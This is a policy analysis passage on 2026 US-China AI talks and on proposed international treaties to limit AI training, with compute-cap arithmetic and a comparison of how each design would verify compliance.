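Official contacts on AI increased during 2026. In May, during a state visit by Trump, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed on what the American statement called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account of that meeting, which War on the Rocks (2026) compares with the American one, mentions continued dialogue and joint prevention of misuse, and stresses that AI must stay under human control.

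In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China next to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

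Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, as Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange went beyond the leaders' conversation.

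Trump's statements have become somewhat friendlier to regulation. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). In a CBS interview in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that put the United States far behind China. After Shenzhen he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News, but he did not say there what they would regulate. In the same week his administration tightened controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, so it was still trying to widen the gap that a treaty between equals would have to close.

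China's stated position also combines caution with ambition. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. War on the Rocks says Beijing considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's security as well as to international security. If a Chinese data centre also served the police or the censors, Beijing would have the same fear about foreign inspectors there that Saddam had about inspectors in his palaces.

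War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to make themselves less opaque and to avoid accidental conflict. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and another is a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. Such measures are not arms control, because they limit no arsenals, and governments can abandon them easily. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them, the Vienna Document.

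The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes closer to a limit, because it rules out a kind of conduct. But Bessent did not define a major military action or mention any way to check that a human had approved one, which an outsider could not tell from watching a drone strike.

The incident channel also leaves a government more discretion than Daley's agreement would. With a channel, a government can choose which incidents to report, usually after they have happened. Under Daley's agreement, it would have to announce its largest training runs beforehand, let monitors follow them and accept a penalty for hiding one.

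## Three stricter treaty designs and what each would have to verify

Daley's agreement would let the United States and China train models of any size as long as they declared the largest runs. Three other proposals are stricter. One would ban large training runs, another would ban sales of powerful chips to states that don't regulate AI, and the third would ban the manufacture of chips that can train new models. Inspectors would have to look for something different under each, and errors that would be tolerable under one treaty would make another fail.

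### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out the first of these bans as a draft treaty of 14 articles. States would prohibit developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits. A yearly conference in Geneva would review the upper threshold, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

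The draft has little on inspection. Each state would report the size and location of its own large concentrations of chips, and the parties would negotiate an inspectorate and its access later. The NPT also left the details of inspection to separate agreements, but the IAEA was already more than a decade old when that treaty entered into force.

Some of Miotti's definitions would have caused trouble. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the cap to train, and anyone can download it, so a ban on possession would oblige states to find and delete copies that nobody can count. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most training at 16 bits or fewer, and one of them could argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP. A single H100 would also reach the lower threshold in

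10²¹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days,

so regulators would have had to supervise the owners of individual chips.

### The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, kept the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and designed an inspection system around it. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and they want to stop its development until someone knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the plan. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives similar terms article by article.

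| Activity | Rule in the annotated draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, hands over the training code and gives inspectors supervised access to the data |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s together or networked | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

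The draft counts operations at 16-bit precision or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. It does not ban existing models, so inspectors would not have to look for copies of Llama.

States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the new inspectorate, the International Superintelligence Agency, certified its destruction. Monitors would also track new chips from the processor and memory factories to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

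Inspectors at declared facilities could use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared calculations. If they still could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This rule would let the treaty start before workload verification is ready. It would also be very expensive, because inspectors can't yet rule out forbidden training at most large data centres, so those centres would have to switch off their chips.

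The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A majority of a 15-member council could order one, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving the site, since 80 H100s fit in about ten servers, which a single truck could carry away. The agency could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so it would need good tips about where to look.

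The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto. The United States and China might find that hard to accept. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council would start with only those two countries. If it also decided by majority, either could block an inspection of itself by voting against it.

### Why the cap is so far below the frontier

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, four months of training at 40% utilisation would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 400 times MIRI's cap.

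Scher and colleagues set the cap so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They point out that some models near the frontier in 2025 took only slightly more compute than the cap, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Better algorithms would make models trained at the cap more capable by the time the treaty took effect.

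They also want to stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. Once such a system existed, a treaty would have to control how people used AI as well as how developers trained it, and inspections would become more invasive. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that today's models help researchers build their successors. A state that broke a high cap would therefore need less time to reach a dangerous system than one that broke a low cap.

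But a low cap makes small violations matter. Eighty H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They cost about $2 million and use about 0.11 MW, little enough for ordinary air conditioning to cool them. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post that introduces Koopmanschap and Barten's study, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. The study could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 chips or more, so a run on 80 chips is probably well below that point.

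The 16-chip rule is MIRI's answer to this problem. The largest cluster that an owner could keep outside a monitored facility would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year,

so it would need five years to reach the cap. However, it could reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model, in six months. An owner who downloaded a strong open model could thus break the treaty on hardware that inspectors do not routinely monitor.

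If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after three years the same 16 chips could take 67 days to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues therefore consider the ban on research into better algorithms essential, although it is the hardest part of their plan to police. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress.

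Scher and colleagues also argue that inspectors must find old chips, even though new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's stock. This is right for a fixed cap, since 80 hidden H100s could break it however many chips everyone else owned.

A more serious objection is that the treaty leaves the big clusters in place, so other states would still have little warning if one openly broke it. A site with 300,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the parties scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they hope that good verification and a readiness to enforce the treaty would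 be enough.

Under the annotated draft, enforcement could extend to cyber sabotage or military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The parties would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The threat of a strike might restrain a small state, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, since each could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Chips only for states that regulate AI

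Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, which would be closer to the NPT. An international agency would certify states that regulate frontier AI adequately, and only certified states could import advanced chips. As under the NPT, states would accept supervision in return for technology they wanted. Companies could keep training large models if a competent regulator supervised them.

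Inspectors would have to count the chips that reach uncertified states and judge whether each certified regulator does its job. The second task can't be done by counting, but aviation has a working precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023. Assessors of AI regulators could similarly read the laws, interview officials and review a sample of their decisions without seeing any company's model weights. Most governments would find this much easier to accept than foreign monitors in their data centres.

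The most serious failure would be a certified state misusing chips it holds legally. Its regulator might supervise private companies well but have no authority over a secret military project. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. To catch such cheating, the agency would need the register and workload verification that other designs require, which would remove much of the advantage of light inspection.

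A state could also collect chips while certified and then leave the treaty. The NPT allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, kept its plutonium. MIRI's annotated draft would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over the chips or make them permanently unusable. If the state refused, the other parties would still have to force it to comply.

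Suppliers may also make exceptions for states they favour. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. It exempted India in 2008, after American lobbying. A chip agreement would face similar pressure from governments whose companies wanted to sell to excluded states.

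*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Free Beacon, rejects an NPT for AI on the grounds that American protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building nuclear weapons. Panda and LaRoche make much the same argument. It is partly right, but it also supports giving states a material reason to comply, as Belfield's agreement would by offering them chips. The offer would matter most to states that cannot make their own.

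China can increasingly supply its own AI chips. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. Huawei still produces far less compute than Nvidia, so a large share of the home market does not mean plentiful supply. But the threat of exclusion weakens as Chinese production grows.

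Beijing would probably also distrust a scheme in which America and its allies controlled both the chips and the standard for receiving them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. If China still refused, exporters would have to keep chips out of the country, where smugglers have probably already taken hundreds of thousands of them.

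### Ending production of chips that can train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of its co-authors, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. For about ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. People could keep using existing AI, but developers would lose the means to build its successors.

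Unlike inference, training has to calculate how each weight should change and then overwrite the weights. That calculation is largely the same kind of multiplication that inference uses, so engineers can't block training just by leaving out the arithmetic.

They could instead make the weights permanent. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen give the example of a chip with one approved model's design and weights built into its circuits, so that nobody could overwrite the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an existing chip of this type, the Taalas HC1, as reaching ten times the performance of a GPU (the H100 is one). Such chips have attracted few buyers because developers replace their models so often. A pause would remove that drawback and give the manufacturers a commercial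 reason to want it to continue.

Holliday also mentions a more flexible chip that would run different models, but only those that had passed safety tests. It would have to recognise an approved model, and its security features might have flaws like those researchers have repeatedly found in other chips. Ansari rates a related technology, hardware proof of how an answer was produced, as close to deployment. The necessary hardware is available in data centres, but AI companies do not yet offer the proof to customers who use their models through an online interface.

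The choice between the two designs affects how easily an evader could use the chips for reinforcement learning. If an evader defeated the approval check, flexible chips could run the model's attempts at tasks while a small hidden cluster of ordinary chips updated the weights. Chips with permanent weights would be of little use for this because they would keep running the old model. Either type could generate training examples for distillation. Sixteen H100s could train the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example in 87 days, but the student would normally be weaker than its teacher, so it would not advance the frontier.

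Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted chips from forbidden ones at the factory, much as American monitors at Votkinsk distinguished the SS-25 from the SS-20. They could examine the design before production and take apart a random sample of finished chips. A secret factory would escape this check, but Fithian considers one unlikely because making advanced chips depends on a few near-monopolies, including the German firm that makes ASML's mirrors. He says China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own but still needs foreign components.

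### What would happen to installed chips

Almost all the AI chips sold so far can train models. Under the hardwired pause, governments would register the vast majority of training-capable chips, inspectors would check that nobody used them to train models, and owners would give them up once enough inference-only chips were available. Until then, the pause would depend on the same unfinished methods for verifying workloads as the MIRI treaty.

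Fithian expects registration to go well because large purchases leave records. An American business that buys $10 million of computers, for example, will report them to the tax authority to claim a large deduction. Such records are a good way to find ordinary commercial chips, but they would not reveal chips that were smuggled or that an army bought in secret. If 5% of these hidden chips failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years.

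A proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons has a similar problem. Pakistan has blocked negotiations on it since 2009, partly because a halt that ignored existing stocks would preserve India's advantage. China, which has far less compute than the United States, could make the same complaint about a halt to chip production. Phasing out installed chips would address that complaint better than a production ban, but the United States would have to give up far more hardware than China.

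The plan's great advantage is that only large-scale cheating would matter at first. Mint estimates that a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond Astra. It would have to pretend all that time that the chips were doing profitable inference. Inspectors could therefore miss thousands of chips early in the pause without losing control of the frontier.

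That margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a model as good as Astra. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, a cheat could train one in the same time with about 400 chips after five years and two chips after ten. If it halved each year, the cheat would need about 3,100 chips after five years and 100 after ten. Those models would only match Astra, which everyone could still use, and the pause might slow algorithmic progress by depriving researchers of large clusters for experiments. Even so, a census that was adequate in the first year could be useless by the tenth. The co-authors accept that the length of the pause depends on efficiency gains, and that cheating could become easier to hide.

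Inference-only chips also give no protection against models that are already dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once such systems exist, governments have to focus on inference, and controls on training become less relevant. Cheaper, faster inference chips could make the problem worse. An approved-models rule would help only if the approving body could recognise a dangerous model, which would bring back the difficulties of capability testing.

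The co-authors acknowledge other risks. The companies that own today's best models could become protected monopolists unless governments regulated them. Scientists might still need chips that can train models, so the co-authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Such a site would need heavy protection, because a state that seized it would gain hardware that everyone else had surrendered.

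In a post of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei rejects any pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. He would have the United States pause first to show China it was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Holliday and his co-authors study only the case in which both governments want to pause if each can check the other.

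### How the designs compare

The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation throughout and, for the declaration agreement, a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The error column gives the smallest hidden stock that could defeat each treaty's purpose, so inspectors would have to keep their errors below that amount.

| Design | What inspectors must count | How much error is tolerable | How intrusive inspection is | What exists today |
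|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration agreement | Large clusters and the training runs on them | Less than 8,000 hidden chips running for a year | Moderate: records, plus monitoring of the largest runs | Some domestic reporting laws; no joint technical office |
| MIRI's compute cap | Every cluster above 16 chips, and the FLOP of each run above 10²² | Less than 80 hidden chips running for a year; even less for further training of existing models | Very high: permanent monitoring, challenge inspections and checks on researchers | Inspectors and cameras could start at once; no global register or proven workload checks |
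| Belfield's chip access | Chips reaching uncertified states; the quality of regulators is a judgement | Less than 8,000 chips leaking to one excluded state, if the aim is to prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there | Low for audits of regulators; high if inspectors also check how certified states use their chips | Export controls and a trial of location checks; no certifying agency |
| Hardwired pause | Factory output by type of chip, and all installed training-capable chips | Perhaps tens of thousands of hidden chips at first; a few hundred after five years if required compute falls threefold a year | High in chip factories; high in data centres until owners give up their old chips | Some chips with built-in weights; no census of old chips or agreed test for new ones |
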